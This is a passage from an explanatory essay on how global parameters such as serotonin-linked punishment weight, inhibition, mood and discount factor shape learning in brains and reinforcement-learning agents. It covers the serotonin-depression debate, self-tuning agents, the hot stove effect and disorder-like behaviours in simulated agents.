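The discount factor γ alone could explain the greater willingness to wait. All the serotonin studies of discounting used delays, and Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest that serotonin may raise γ. But γ hardly matters when a punishment comes right after a choice, as it usually does in these tasks, so it can't easily explain the effect on learning from punishment. It doesn't explain the reflexes either.

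A single learning rate doesn't explain the results any better, because learning from rewards didn't clearly change. A separate learning rate for bad outcomes, α⁻, fits the second result but doesn't explain the other two.

The punishment weight, λ, is harder to judge, because faster learning from punishment and greater sensitivity to it can look the same. After a first loss of 1, an agent lowers its estimate by α⁻ × λ, which is 0.15 both when α⁻ = 0.1 and λ = 1.5 and when α⁻ = 0.15 and λ = 1. The two agents differ only after repeated losses, as the first settles on an estimate of −1.5 and the second on −1. In the few studies that estimated both quantities, more serotonin was associated with faster learning from punishment but less sensitivity to it. If those results are right, serotonin moves α⁻ and λ in opposite directions, and it would be wrong to call it the weight of punishment.

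Boureau and Dayan's combination of an opponent and a brake fits the pattern best. It predicts the effects on punishment and reflexes and can explain the patience as restraint, but it does so by giving serotonin two roles. It also needs an explanation for why animals without serotonin learn fear so well. The trials therefore give some support to a link between serotonin and punishment, and rather less to any theory in which serotonin sets a single parameter.

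### The same chemical in different places

A single global parameter should have the same value throughout the brain at any moment. A Stanford University team led by Robert Malenka and Daniel Cardozo Pinto engineered mice so that the team could record and control both dopamine and serotonin in the same animal (*Dopamine and Serotonin Work in Opposition for Effective Learning*, Neuroscience News, 2024). When a mouse received a sweet reward, dopamine rose and serotonin fell in the nucleus accumbens.

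They then used light to blunt these responses while mice learned that a tone and a flashing light predicted the reward. Blunting either response alone impaired learning modestly, and blunting both disrupted it severely. Producing the dopamine rise and the serotonin dip together was enough to teach mice a new association. When each part of a box brought a different kind of stimulation, the mice gathered in the part where stimulation produced both changes.

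In The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning*, Dayan comments that the work "partially recapitulates" the 2002 proposal but raises many more questions. The result appears to strongly support an opponent theory, but the dip alone can't distinguish that theory from the value code, which also predicts that serotonin neurons will fire less while an animal consumes a reward (fourth row of the table of firing rates). A reward cue is a better test because it should excite neurons that carry value but not neurons that oppose dopamine. Reward cues did excite Cohen's neurons, but these may not be the neurons that supply the accumbens.

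The opposition is less obvious in people. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) gave volunteers either a drug that raises dopamine or an SSRI. As the title indicates, the drugs had different but not opposite effects.

Serotonin also doesn't fall everywhere when a mouse gets a reward. In the dorsomedial striatum, a neighbouring region, *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* links greater serotonin release to more valuable rewards. If serotonin rises in one region and falls in another in response to the same kind of event, no single number can describe it. However, the two results come from different laboratories and tasks, so recording from both regions in the same mouse would be more convincing.

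The effects of serotonin also depend on where it acts. Browne, Abela and colleagues (2018), in *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward*, found that serotonin fibres in the ventral tegmental area, but not those in the accumbens, reduced how much animals worked for rewards. *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits* (2026) compares two connected regions that help to distinguish good events from bad. Activating serotonin fibres in one region sharpened this distinction in both regions while a stimulus was present. Activating them in the other blurred it during the stimulus and sharpened it afterwards.

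Much of this variety may come from the receptors, the proteins through which serotonin acts on a cell. Mammals have at least 14 types. Boureau and Dayan point out that two of them, 2A and 2C, have opposite effects on dopamine release in the accumbens, and that 2A is linked to more impulsive behaviour and 2C generally to less. This pattern has exceptions. According to *A Role for Serotonin in Modulating Opposing Drive and Brake Circuits*, drugs that activate the 2C receptor have made animals respond too early more often in some experiments and less often in others, partly because some of the drugs also act on 2A. In *The Serotonin 1B Receptor Modulates Striatal Activity Differentially Based on Behavioral Context*, Ng, Sharma and Nautiyal (2026) found that the effect of removing a third type, 1B, on neurons in the dorsomedial striatum of mice depended on what the animals were doing.

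Serotonin could act as a global parameter even though it has different receptors. A program could store one number and use it to raise γ in one module and lower α in another, which is roughly how Doya's newer theory works. A bad setting would still disturb the whole system at once. Different *levels* of serotonin in different places are a greater problem for this view, because then there are several numbers, and each can be set badly on its own.

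It is doubtful, then, that a single parameter acts on the whole brain. This weakens the inference from patients to machines, because depression may not be a fault in a single global setting.

### Does low serotonin cause depression?

Subject to the reservations above, the trials show that changing serotonin can change how people learn and choose. The claim that people become depressed because they have too little serotonin is separate, since serotonin could affect learning without being scarce in depressed people.

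A public dispute over the second claim began in 2022, when the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues published an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They covered several lines of research, including levels of serotonin and its breakdown products, serotonin receptors, experiments that restricted tryptophan, and the gene for the protein that reabsorbs serotonin. They found no consistent evidence that low serotonin causes depression. Restricting tryptophan did not lower mood in most healthy volunteers, and very large genetic studies found no link between the gene and depression.

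Sameer Jauhar and many other researchers replied in 2023 that the review used flawed methods and undervalued some of the evidence. They argued that restricting tryptophan can bring symptoms back in people who have recovered from depression, and that depressed people tend to have less tryptophan in their blood. They also cited brain imaging that suggests a disturbed serotonin system, and the benefit some patients get from SSRIs.

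The two sides disagree less than the headlines implied, because "serotonin is involved in depression" is a much weaker claim than "a shortage of serotonin causes depression". If lowering serotonin in the tryptophan experiments brings symptoms back only in people who are already vulnerable, serotonin may help to keep them well, but something else must have made them vulnerable. The success of SSRIs is weak evidence for a shortage, for the reason Mainen gave when he criticised reverse inference. Patients also usually take weeks to improve, long after the drugs have raised serotonin.

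*Fifty years on* (2023) starts instead from the question of what serotonin contributes to information processing in the brain. It acknowledges that researchers have not identified serotonin's signal as convincingly as dopamine's. Until they do, it is hard to say how a serotonin shortage would affect behaviour.

The learning experiments can't settle the dispute, since all of Mkrtchian's volunteers were healthy. They also don't show how antidepressants work. Drugs that target dopamine and drugs that target serotonin relieve depression about equally well on average, although the two chemicals affect different kinds of learning. Mkrtchian and colleagues hope that tests of learning might predict which drug will help which patient, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

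In the pooled results, more serotonin made people learn more from punishment and hold back more when they expected it. If that applies to patients, raising serotonin seems more likely to cause depression than to treat it. Langley's results after three weeks would fit a treatment better, if they hold up. In 2008, Dayan and Quentin Huys had suggested another way to resolve the conflict, with a simulation in which the harm comes when serotonin falls after an agent has learned to rely on the inhibition it provides.

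## What happens when a parameter changes during or after learning

When a global parameter changes, the agent keeps the value estimates it learned under the old setting, and these may be wrong for the new one. *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* (Dayan and Huys, 2008) uses this effect to explain how a fall in serotonin could bring on depression even though serotonin seems tied to punishment.

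### A brake that fails after learning

Their simulated agent has trains of thought. Each train starts in one of 800 internal states, may pass through others, and ends in one of 200 outcomes, half pleasant and half unpleasant. Half of the internal states lead mostly to pleasant outcomes, and the rest lead mostly to unpleasant ones. The internal states give no reward themselves, so their value depends on the outcomes they lead to, as the corridor's value depended on the office.

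Serotonin acts as a brake on thoughts that are heading somewhere bad. If a state's value estimate, V, is zero or more, the train always continues. If V is negative, the chance that it continues is:

exp(strength × V)

A single number, the strength of the brake, represents serotonin. At a strength of 20, a state with an estimate of −0.1 stops the train 86% of the time. At 0, the brake has no effect. After a stop, the agent begins a new train in a random state and learns nothing from the one it abandoned.

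The brake therefore keeps the agent from finding out how bad the bad states are. All estimates start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.05. For a state whose true value is −0.4, learning at a strength of 20 would go roughly like this:

| Times the agent has followed the thought through | Value estimate | Chance of continuing next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.02 | 67% |
| 5 | −0.09 | 16% |
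| 10 | −0.16 | 4% |
| 20 | −0.26 | 0.6% |

After following the thought ten times, the agent will on average meet it another 25 times before it learns anything more about it.

In the simulation, after 20,000 trains with the brake at a strength of 20, the agent estimated the good states well but greatly underestimated how bad the bad ones were. These errors did little harm because the brake kept the agent away from most unpleasant outcomes, and its average reward was higher than it would have been without a brake.

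Dayan and Huys then cut the strength to 0 and allowed no further learning. The average reward dropped from positive to slightly negative. Good and bad outcomes roughly balance in this world, so an agent without a brake should average about zero, and they attributed the small shortfall to chance in the sampled outcomes. The agent also met large unpleasant surprises, while its surprises at pleasant outcomes hardly changed. In the example above, an agent with an estimate of −0.16 now gets −0.4 every time it enters the state, a prediction error of −0.24 that used to occur on one visit in 25.

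This addresses the puzzle about antidepressants, because the harm in the model comes from losing inhibition after learning to depend on it. Raising the inhibition strength back to 20 makes the same overly optimistic estimates harmless again, so a drug that raises serotonin could help. The model would also explain why restricting tryptophan can bring symptoms back in people who have recovered from depression.

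The lesson applies to global parameters other than serotonin, because a value estimate predicts outcomes under a particular policy, and a global parameter can change that policy everywhere at once. An agent that had learned with no brake would have earned no more than this one did after the drop, but it would have expected −0.4, so the outcome would not have been worse than it predicted.

### What the model leaves out

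Halting learning at the moment of the drop isolates the mismatch but leaves out how the agent would adapt. If it kept learning, its estimates for the bad states would fall to their true values and the surprises would fade. Its average reward would stay near zero unless it could also learn to choose better thoughts, which the basic model doesn't allow.

Dayan and Huys tried two variations. In the first, the agent strongly preferred thoughts that led to better states. It did better without the brake, because every bad state had at least one exit to a good one, and the brake kept the agent from reaching it. In the second, new trains of thought tended to start in bad states, much as depressed people tend to recall bad memories. Without the brake, the agent spent only 27% of its time among the better states, compared with 50% when trains started at random.

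So the basic model produces a shock rather than a lasting depression. Dayan and Huys suggest that a run of unexplained punishments might look uncontrollable to the agent and lead to learned helplessness, but they didn't simulate this step. The model also doesn't include a reason for serotonin to fall. They concede that the model may suit anxiety better than depression, and that only about half of people who have recovered from depression respond to tryptophan restriction. They also drew on a link between depression and the gene for the protein that reabsorbs serotonin, but later, very large genetic studies did not find this link.

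### When mood feeds on itself

A parameter can also change because of the agent's own results. If it then alters how the agent perceives its next results, the two can drive each other. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, analysed this loop in the model of mood introduced earlier. In the full version, the agent makes these calculations in order after each reward, r:

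δ = r × bᵐ − V

h ← h + η(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

V ← V + αδ

The simplified version used h, the running record of prediction errors, directly as the mood, m. Here, the third line first squeezes h to between −1 and 1 to get m. At b = 1, mood doesn't affect how the agent perceives rewards.

Suppose the courier robot's mood is neutral and it has learned to expect a reward of 10 from every delivery. One delivery then gives a reward of 12, and all later ones give 10 again. α and η are both 0.5, which keeps the run short.

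| Delivery | Estimate if b = 1 | Estimate if b = 1.1 | Estimate if b = 1.5 | Mood if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pays 12) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | +0.76 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 14.4 | +0.79 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 7.0 | −0.71 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 | +1.00 |
| 19 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.6 | +0.80 |

At b = 1.1, the estimate oscillates and then settles. At b = 1.5, the robot's good mood makes the second delivery's reward count as 13.6. This again exceeds the robot's estimate, so its mood improves further. By the sixth delivery, the estimate is higher than even the inflated reward. The robot's mood then drops sharply, and a reward of 10 soon counts as only 6.7. The estimate falls to about 7 before the rewards start to exceed it again. The cycle then repeats about every 14 deliveries, although the actual reward is always 10.

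According to Eldar and Niv's analysis, the loop keeps swinging if:

b > exp((1 + α/η)/r)

The limit depends on the size of the rewards. With equal rates and a reward of 10, it is about 1.22. The moody robot described earlier, with b = 2 and a reward of 1, is safely below its limit of 7.4, but it would start to swing if its designer multiplied every reward by ten. Slow learning also lowers the limit, because expectations take longer to catch up with mood. If α is a tenth of η, the limit for a reward of 10 is about 1.12.

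Eldar and Niv found that the model has only one resting point, where the estimate is correct and mood is neutral. The model can therefore produce spells of pessimism but not permanent pessimism, at least while the agent keeps collecting the reward. This pattern is closer to bipolar disorder than to unbroken depression.

Eldar and colleagues later applied the loop to depressive episodes. A bad mood that is too intense makes outcomes seem worse, which worsens the mood until expectations fall far enough to match the distorted outcomes. They cite evidence that drugs acting on serotonin change patients' emotional bias in perception before they visibly change mood, as one would expect if biased perception helps sustain the mood. They also describe how excessive optimism can lead to low mood, because an agent that learns too slowly from bad surprises keeps being disappointed. Dayan and Huys's agent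 is in a similar position after it loses its brake.

### How much of the loop the experiment tested

Eldar and Niv tested this model in the wheel-of-fortune experiment described earlier, with 56 participants. On a scale from −5 to 5, winning $7 raised people's ratings of how they felt by 0.38, and losing $7 lowered them by 0.97. The difference was no longer clear by the third game. Among people with less stable moods, the striatum responded more strongly to a 25-cent reward after a win on the wheel, and more weakly after a loss. The wheel did not change people's estimates of how *often* each machine paid. This supports the idea that mood changed the perceived size of a reward.

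When Eldar and Niv fitted the model to each person's choices, people with less stable moods tended to have a higher b, though the correlation was only 0.30. The experiment covered one pass through the loop, in which an outcome changed people's mood and their mood changed how they perceived later outcomes. It did not show moods swinging by themselves, and real mood cycles usually last months. Eldar and Niv acknowledge that testing for such swings would take a series of mood-changing events.

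Unstable moods may also affect the inverse temperature β. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* compared people's daily mood ratings with their choices in a task they did at home. People with less stable moods chose more randomly, as if their β were lower, but showed no clear difference in sensitivity to losses.

### Agents that tune their own discount factor

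Doya began with the complaint that a human expert had to retune every learning robot. One remedy is to let the agent adjust its own parameters as it learns. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the discount factor γ with a method that repeats three steps:

1. The agent updates its network using the current γ.
2. The program scores the updated network on further experience, using a fixed reference discount factor, γ′.
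3. The program calculates how a slightly different γ in the first step would have changed this score, and moves γ in the direction that would have improved it.

Suppose the courier robot's γ is 0.5, so its estimates have settled at 10 for the corridor and 5 for the dock. With a reference γ′ of 0.9, the dock's value on the next trip comes out at 9. A γ of 0.6 in the last update would have raised the dock's estimate by α × 0.1 × 10, or 0.1 if α is 0.1. That would have brought the estimate closer to 9, so the program raises γ a little.

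Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari video games, with scores scaled so that a human player gets 100%. The median score was 212% with γ fixed at 0.995 and 268% with self-tuning that used 0.995 as the reference value. On a second standard test, which starts the games differently, the gain was smaller, from 257% to 276%.

These gains depended on solving the problem Dayan and Huys described. When γ changes, the network's value estimates still reflect the old γ. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the network the current γ as an extra input, so it could learn suitable estimates for each γ. Without this input, the self-tuning agent scored only 183%, worse than the agent that never changed γ. Dayan and Huys's agent has no such input for the strength of its brake.

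Self-tuning can correct a badly chosen γ, but a person still has to choose γ′. If γ′ were 0.85, the robot's 20-step trip to the distant building would still count as a loss, so tuning would not favour it. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) extends the method to the whole target towards which the agent moves its estimates, but it also needs an outer measure of success to guide the tuning.

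### Settings that follow uncertainty

Other agents adjust their parameters by a rule that engineers write in advance, often with neuromodulators in mind. The agent that Lee and colleagues based on Doya's mapping keeps several independent sets of value estimates. Their disagreement, D, measures how much the agent has yet to learn, and N measures how noisy the rewards are. The agent then sets:

α = D/(D + N)

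β = 1/D

For β, it averages D over all available actions. If D is 4 and N is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.25, so the agent learns fast and chooses almost at random. When D falls to 0.1, α drops to 0.09 and β rises to 10.

Lee and colleagues tested this agent on repeated choices among five options whose average rewards and noise changed without warning. After each change, the learning rate jumped and then declined. The agent initially lost more reward than the other agents under the new conditions, but it did better by the end and lost less overall. Versions given the true uncertainty did better still, so measuring uncertainty more accurately improves performance.

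A bad measurement could disturb both parameters at once. Suppose all the sets give nearly the same outdated estimate, so D is only 0.01. Then α is about 0.01 and β is 100, so the agent barely learns and rarely tries other actions. The agent didn't get stuck this way in the tests, but the formulas allow it.

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) has the closest of these designs to an artificial mood. Its agent has a "meta-trust" level between 0 and 1 that scales its learning rate. This level rises a little when prediction errors vary less than they recently have on average, and falls by more when they don't. Meta-trust affects all learning, changes gradually and responds to outcomes, so it passes the four tests for a mood-like modulator.

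The unequal steps are meant to make the agent cautious, but they could make trust fall when nothing is wrong. In a steady environment, the variation in prediction errors will be above its recent average about half the time. If trust rises by 0.01 or falls by 0.05 each round, it loses about 0.02 per round on average and goes from 1 to 0 in about 50 rounds. If low trust can bring the learning rate close to zero, the agent will then stop learning.

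In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler trigger that cut the learning rate by 15% whenever the agent's reward dropped sharply. They took 23 saved stages of a trained agent, damaged each one by randomly reversing its learning signal, and then gave it time to recover. The agent with the controller finished with a higher reward in 13 cases and the ordinary agent in 10, which is hardly better than chance. Some agents did not recover within the training time. The paper's conclusion that the method substantially reduces training failures is much stronger than these results justify.

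### Tuning over too short a window

A self-tuning agent can also change a good setting for the worse if the benefits arrive too late to be included in the tuning. During the renovation, the courier robot visits the office on one trip in ten, and each visit earns 3 less on average than the mailroom. Suppose a program adjusts how often the robot explores based on its last 20 trips. Exploring only loses reward over those trips, so the program reduces it to almost nothing, which saves about 60 in reward over a renovation of 200 trips.

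When the office reopens, the self-tuned robot no longer goes there, so it gets no results that would lead its tuner to increase exploration again. The tuner is meant to correct the setting, but it keeps the robot stuck with a bad policy. A robot that had kept exploring, with α at 0.1, would notice the improvement after about 70 trips and would earn about 370 more than the self-tuned robot over the first 200 trips after the renovation.

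Xu and colleagues' tuner also had a very short window, counting only the immediate effect of a single update. They thought this might often be enough, and it worked well in the games they tested. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes looking one update ahead as the usual practice, but cites later work in which looking several updates ahead did better.

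The best recent evidence of harm from a short window comes from learned optimisers, which are neural networks trained to update the weights of other networks. Engineers train them on many practice runs, usually starting each from scratch. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) argues that this focuses too much of the training on early steps, which the optimiser already handles well, and too little on later stages, where failures are common. Part of its remedy is to save some runs at later stages and resume practice from there.

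The same paper describes how one bad episode can have lasting effects. Early in its training, an optimiser can make a practice run diverge, and the resulting large errors distort the running averages that control the optimiser's own learning. This distortion can persist after the practice run has recovered, and it can't be detected from the run's performance alone.

Language models that train on their own output can also improve for a while and then deteriorate. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models learned to ignore the question and answer with a fixed template. The researchers who reported that case blamed the self-reinforcing effect of imperfect feedback, so it is related to the problem of a badly tuned global parameter but is not an example of it. None of these works reports an agent whose tuning of γ, α, β or λ led to lasting inaction.

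### Low expectations as a setting

A tuner may also depend on the agent's own forecast of how well it will do. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derived the best learning rate for an agent that gains from performing well but pays a cost for learning fast. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards and the cost grows with the square of the learning rate, the answer is:

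α = √((expected final performance − current performance)/cost)

The agent should learn fast at first and slow down as it approaches its final level of performance. Suppose its performance is 0.5 and could reach 0.9, and the cost factor is 1. The best learning rate α is then √0.4, or about 0.63. If the agent expects to reach only 0.6, it sets α to √0.1, which is half the best rate. If it expects no improvement, it sets α to zero and doesn't improve, which seems to confirm its expectation.

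This pessimism is about learning rather than rewards, and it could sustain itself unless something else raised the forecast. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that an agent could make the forecast by recalling how similar attempts at learning turned out. An agent with a history of failures might then put too little into the next attempt. But moderate errors in the forecast are not very harmful. In their simulations, an agent whose forecast was wrong by up to 20% still did better than one with the best fixed learning rate.

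### Is there a tuner that always works?

A tuner cannot always match the best fixed setting, at least in some bandit problems, a standard kind of problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The agent's regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (2025) proves that, for some families of bandit problems and learning algorithms, every tuner has at least one problem on which its regret stays proportionally higher than that of the best fixed setting, however long it runs.

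Tuning can still be useful despite the proof, since the best setting is rarely known in advance and a tuner may come close to it. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) proposes choosing among several agents with different settings or starting points while they learn. The aim is to perform about as well as the best agent without knowing beforehand which one that is. If one agent falls into inaction, the whole system can keep working as long as the selector continues to try the others.

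A longer window or a wider choice of settings does not help if the tuning optimizes for the wrong goal. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) simulated a population that fed on a shared resource. Each agent had a mood based on Eldar's model, and evolution tuned how mood affected the amount it ate. When the agents simply competed, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood, because restraint left more food for their rivals. The resource ran out and the population collapsed. When agents could punish those who took too much, they evolved to eat less in a bad mood.

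## Why avoidance and inaction outlast their cause

Correcting a bad global parameter does not necessarily correct the behaviour it produced. An agent that gathers its own experience learns only about the actions it takes, so once a bad setting has taught it to avoid something, it may never learn that avoiding it has become a mistake.

### The hot stove effect

After the renovation, a courier robot that overestimated the office needed about 77 trips to correct its estimate, while one that underestimated it needed about 690. The same asymmetry appears wherever an agent's estimates determine what it tries next. An agent tries an option it overrates and gets disappointing results, which correct the estimate, but it leaves an option it underrates alone, so that estimate stays wrong.

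*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the hot stove effect. A cat that has jumped on a hot stove will not do so again. Fujikawa adds, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that it will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and novelty. A risky option is more likely to start with a run of bad results, and a new option has no earlier successes to offset a bad start.

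Suppose the courier robot values resting at 0 and acting at −1, and its inverse temperature β is 5. Its chance of acting is:

1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 1/149

The formula uses the robot's estimate rather than the actual reward, so the robot acts about once in 150 choices no matter how good acting has become. If acting now always gives a reward of +1 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the first attempt raises the estimate only to −0.8. The robot needs seven attempts to raise it above 0. On average, it takes 149 choices to make the first attempt, another 56 to make the second, another 23 to make the third, and about 250 in total to make all seven.

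A robot with the opposite error expects a reward of +1 for acting when the reward is now −1. It also needs seven attempts, but makes them within about nine choices.

The wait rises steeply with β. The robot would make its first attempt after about four choices at β = 1, and after about 22,000 at β = 10. A higher punishment weight λ also lengthens the wait, because the wait depends on β multiplied by the gap between the two estimates. If λ had been twice as high when the robot learned that acting was bad, its estimate for acting would be −2, and at β = 5 it would again wait about 22,000 choices. Trimmer's resting animals tried again much sooner because they knew that conditions change, whereas this robot's estimate stays the same while it rests.

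### Bias without complete avoidance

An agent can become too pessimistic about an option even if it never stops trying it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an agent that draws two rewards from an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent draws ten more if the first two average more than 0, and only one more otherwise. It then takes the plain average of all the rewards.

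If the first two rewards average +1, the ten later rewards dilute this good start, and the expected final average is 1/6. If the first two average −1, only one more reward follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts leave larger errors, so the errors don't cancel. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is about −0.14, and 59% of agents end up below 0.

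Careful reasoning solves only part of the problem. Denrell considers ideal Bayesian learners, which know how good options tend to be and give evidence its proper weight. Their beliefs are right on average, but if rewards and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, and a better first impression always leads to more sampling, most of these learners still end up with beliefs below that average, while a minority with higher beliefs make up the difference.

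Denrell's bias fades as the samples accumulate, because a plain average eventually converges on the truth. An agent with a constant α keeps discarding old evidence, so its bias need not fade. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, describe a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the safe option more often, although it pays less, if:

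α(β + 1) > 2

This threshold follows from how long the agent waits between risky choices. Its estimate of the risky option, V, fluctuates around 1.5 with a variance of α/(2 − α), the noise that a constant learning rate leaves. While the estimate is at V, the agent makes on average 1 + exp(β(1 − V)) choices before it takes the risky option again. An unusually high V can't shorten this below one choice, but an unusually low V can make it extremely long. Averaging over all values of V gives the long-run share of risky choices:

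share = 1/(1 + exp(β²α/(2(2 − α)) − β/2))

At β = 7, this share is 90% if α is 0.1, but only about 1% if α is 0.5. When α is 0.5, the agent's estimate is often right or too high, but the agent spends nearly all its time in the long waits that follow bad luck.

A learning rate that treats good and bad outcomes alike does not bias an agent by itself. But combined with strict choice, it can leave the agent with a preference for the worse option that further experience at the same settings will not remove. This can happen at ordinary parameter values. When the learning rate α is 0.5, the threshold for choice strictness β is 3.

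### Distrust of one's own later choices

In these examples the agent avoids only the option that once went badly, whereas anxious people often avoid situations far removed from any danger. The psychiatry researcher Vanessa Brown describes the usual clinical account, in which anxious people have learned to expect too much threat and avoidance maintains that expectation. But Brown adds that laboratory studies have not consistently found that anxious people learn too strongly from unpleasant events.

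Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, propose that the fault lies in what people expect of their own later choices. A danger that someone can reliably avoid later should hardly matter now. Cars are dangerous, but a pedestrian who can count on herself to obey the signals gains little by staying indoors. Q-learning makes the same assumption, because it values the next state by the best action available there. Zorowitz and colleagues replace that value with a mixture:

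w × (value of the best action) + (1 − w) × (value of the worst action)

When w = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. When w is lower, the agent values every situation as if it might choose badly there. This assumption is wrong, because the agent always takes the action with the highest value estimate.

Suppose the courier robot has to pass three corners. At the last one, one door leads to the office, for a reward of 10, and another to a stairwell, where the robot would fall and lose 10. At the first two corners, it can go on or return to the dock for 0. Without discounting, its estimates are:

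| w | Last corner | Second corner | First corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

At w = 0.4 the robot never leaves its dock, where waiting is worth 0. If it left, it would always choose the office.

Zorowitz and colleagues found the same spread in an open grid with one reward of 10 and one loss of 10. At w = 1, every square except the one with the loss had a positive value. At w = 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the loss, and at w = 0 they spread further and the agent's route curved away from it. In a simulation of learning at w = 0.6, the agent came to expect no reward anywhere and stopped acting. They compare this to the way anxiety often comes before depression.

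Some evidence from people fits the model. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, volunteers collected points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones, which attacked immediately. Distrust of later choices can matter only when a predator is slow enough to leave time for them. However, the evidence does not establish that people distrust *themselves*. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that an agent would behave much the same if it believed the world would respond badly to good choices.

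In this model, too, the behaviour can outlast its cause. If therapy restored w to 1, the low estimates would remain in memory, and someone who learned only by direct experience would have to revisit many situations to correct them. The robot would still value the first corner at −0.7, so it would stay at its dock. Dayan and Huys's agent also had old estimates that did not match a new setting, but it kept encountering the outcomes that could have corrected them.

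### Seven ways to disturb an agent

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) directly tested whether behaviour outlasts its cause. Prasad used PPO to train agents to reach goals in small grid worlds, some with lava or moving obstacles, and disturbed each agent by changing a single quantity, or "knob". Prasad chose the main measure for each knob before the experiments. Most results are averages over ten agents, and the anxiety-like ones are averages over thirty.

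| Behaviour | Knob | Measure | Without the knob | Four settings, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety-like | Penalty for having threats in view | Choice of a large reward beside lava over a small safe one | 0.73 | 0.43, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Mania-like | Penalty for having threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.26, 0.70 |
| Checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint, halved at each return | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.26, 0.29 |
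| Depression-like | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Impulsive | Lower γ (0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6) | Choice of a near reward over a larger far one | 0.46 | 0.61, 0.56, 1.00, 0.94 |
| Addiction-like | Bonus on one tile, as often as the agent likes | Share of time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.50, 0.76 |
| Trauma-like | Shock on the short route to the goal | Distance kept from the shock | 2.2 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.9, 5.8 |

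The anxiety-like avoidance depended on a penalty tied to real threats. When Prasad kept the penalty's size and frequency but scrambled its timing, the agents largely stopped avoiding the lava.

The effort cost works more like a switch, although Prasad describes all seven effects as graded. Agents moved almost normally when each forward step cost 0.02 and not at all when it cost 0.05. In another lava world, agents always reached the goal without an effort cost, but a cost of 0.01 stopped them, even though crossing the small grid would cost only about 0.1 in total. These agents probably stopped moving before they had found the goal often enough to learn its value, as the underpowered car did in its valley.

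The effort cost also stopped agents in a three-dimensional world, where they saw images instead of a symbolic map. The addiction-like behaviour also appeared there. The anxiety-like behaviour could not be tested there, because even undisturbed agents always took the safe route.

One bad setting can hide the effects of another. The stronger mania-like penalties alone led to death rates of 70% to 82%, but no agents died if γ was also lowered to 0.8 or 0.6. According to Prasad, an agent needs several committed steps to reach the lava, and a short-sighted agent does not take them. Someone who noticed and corrected only the low γ might therefore leave the more dangerous fault in place and cause the deaths that the low γ had prevented.

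Prasad's agents also became inactive when no knob was applied. With PPO's common default settings, agents in a world with moving obstacles turned on the spot until time ran out. Prasad reports solving this by quadrupling the learning rate and tripling the weight of a bonus for varied actions, although undisturbed agents in that world still succeeded only 30% of the time. Both settings are ordinary hyperparameters, so this side result fits the idea of a badly set global parameter better than most of the seven knobs do.

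### Removing the cause

Prasad then further trained five of the most disturbed agents of each kind, once with the global parameter still in place and once without it.

| Behaviour | Measure | Knob kept | Knob removed | Agents that never had the knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania-like | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Addiction-like | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
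| Depression-like | Share of actions that move forward | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Anxiety-like | Choice of the large reward beside lava | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Trauma-like | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 | Not reported |
| Impulsive | Choice of the far reward | 0.11 | 0.00 | About half |

The hot stove effect explains most of this pattern. An agent that spends its time on the bonus tile finds out at once when the bonus stops, and an agent that keeps returning to a checkpoint soon learns that the visits no longer earn a reward. But an agent that has learned to avoid the lava, or to take the long way round a shock, doesn't find out when the danger is gone, because its safe route still works and nothing prompts it to try the other one.

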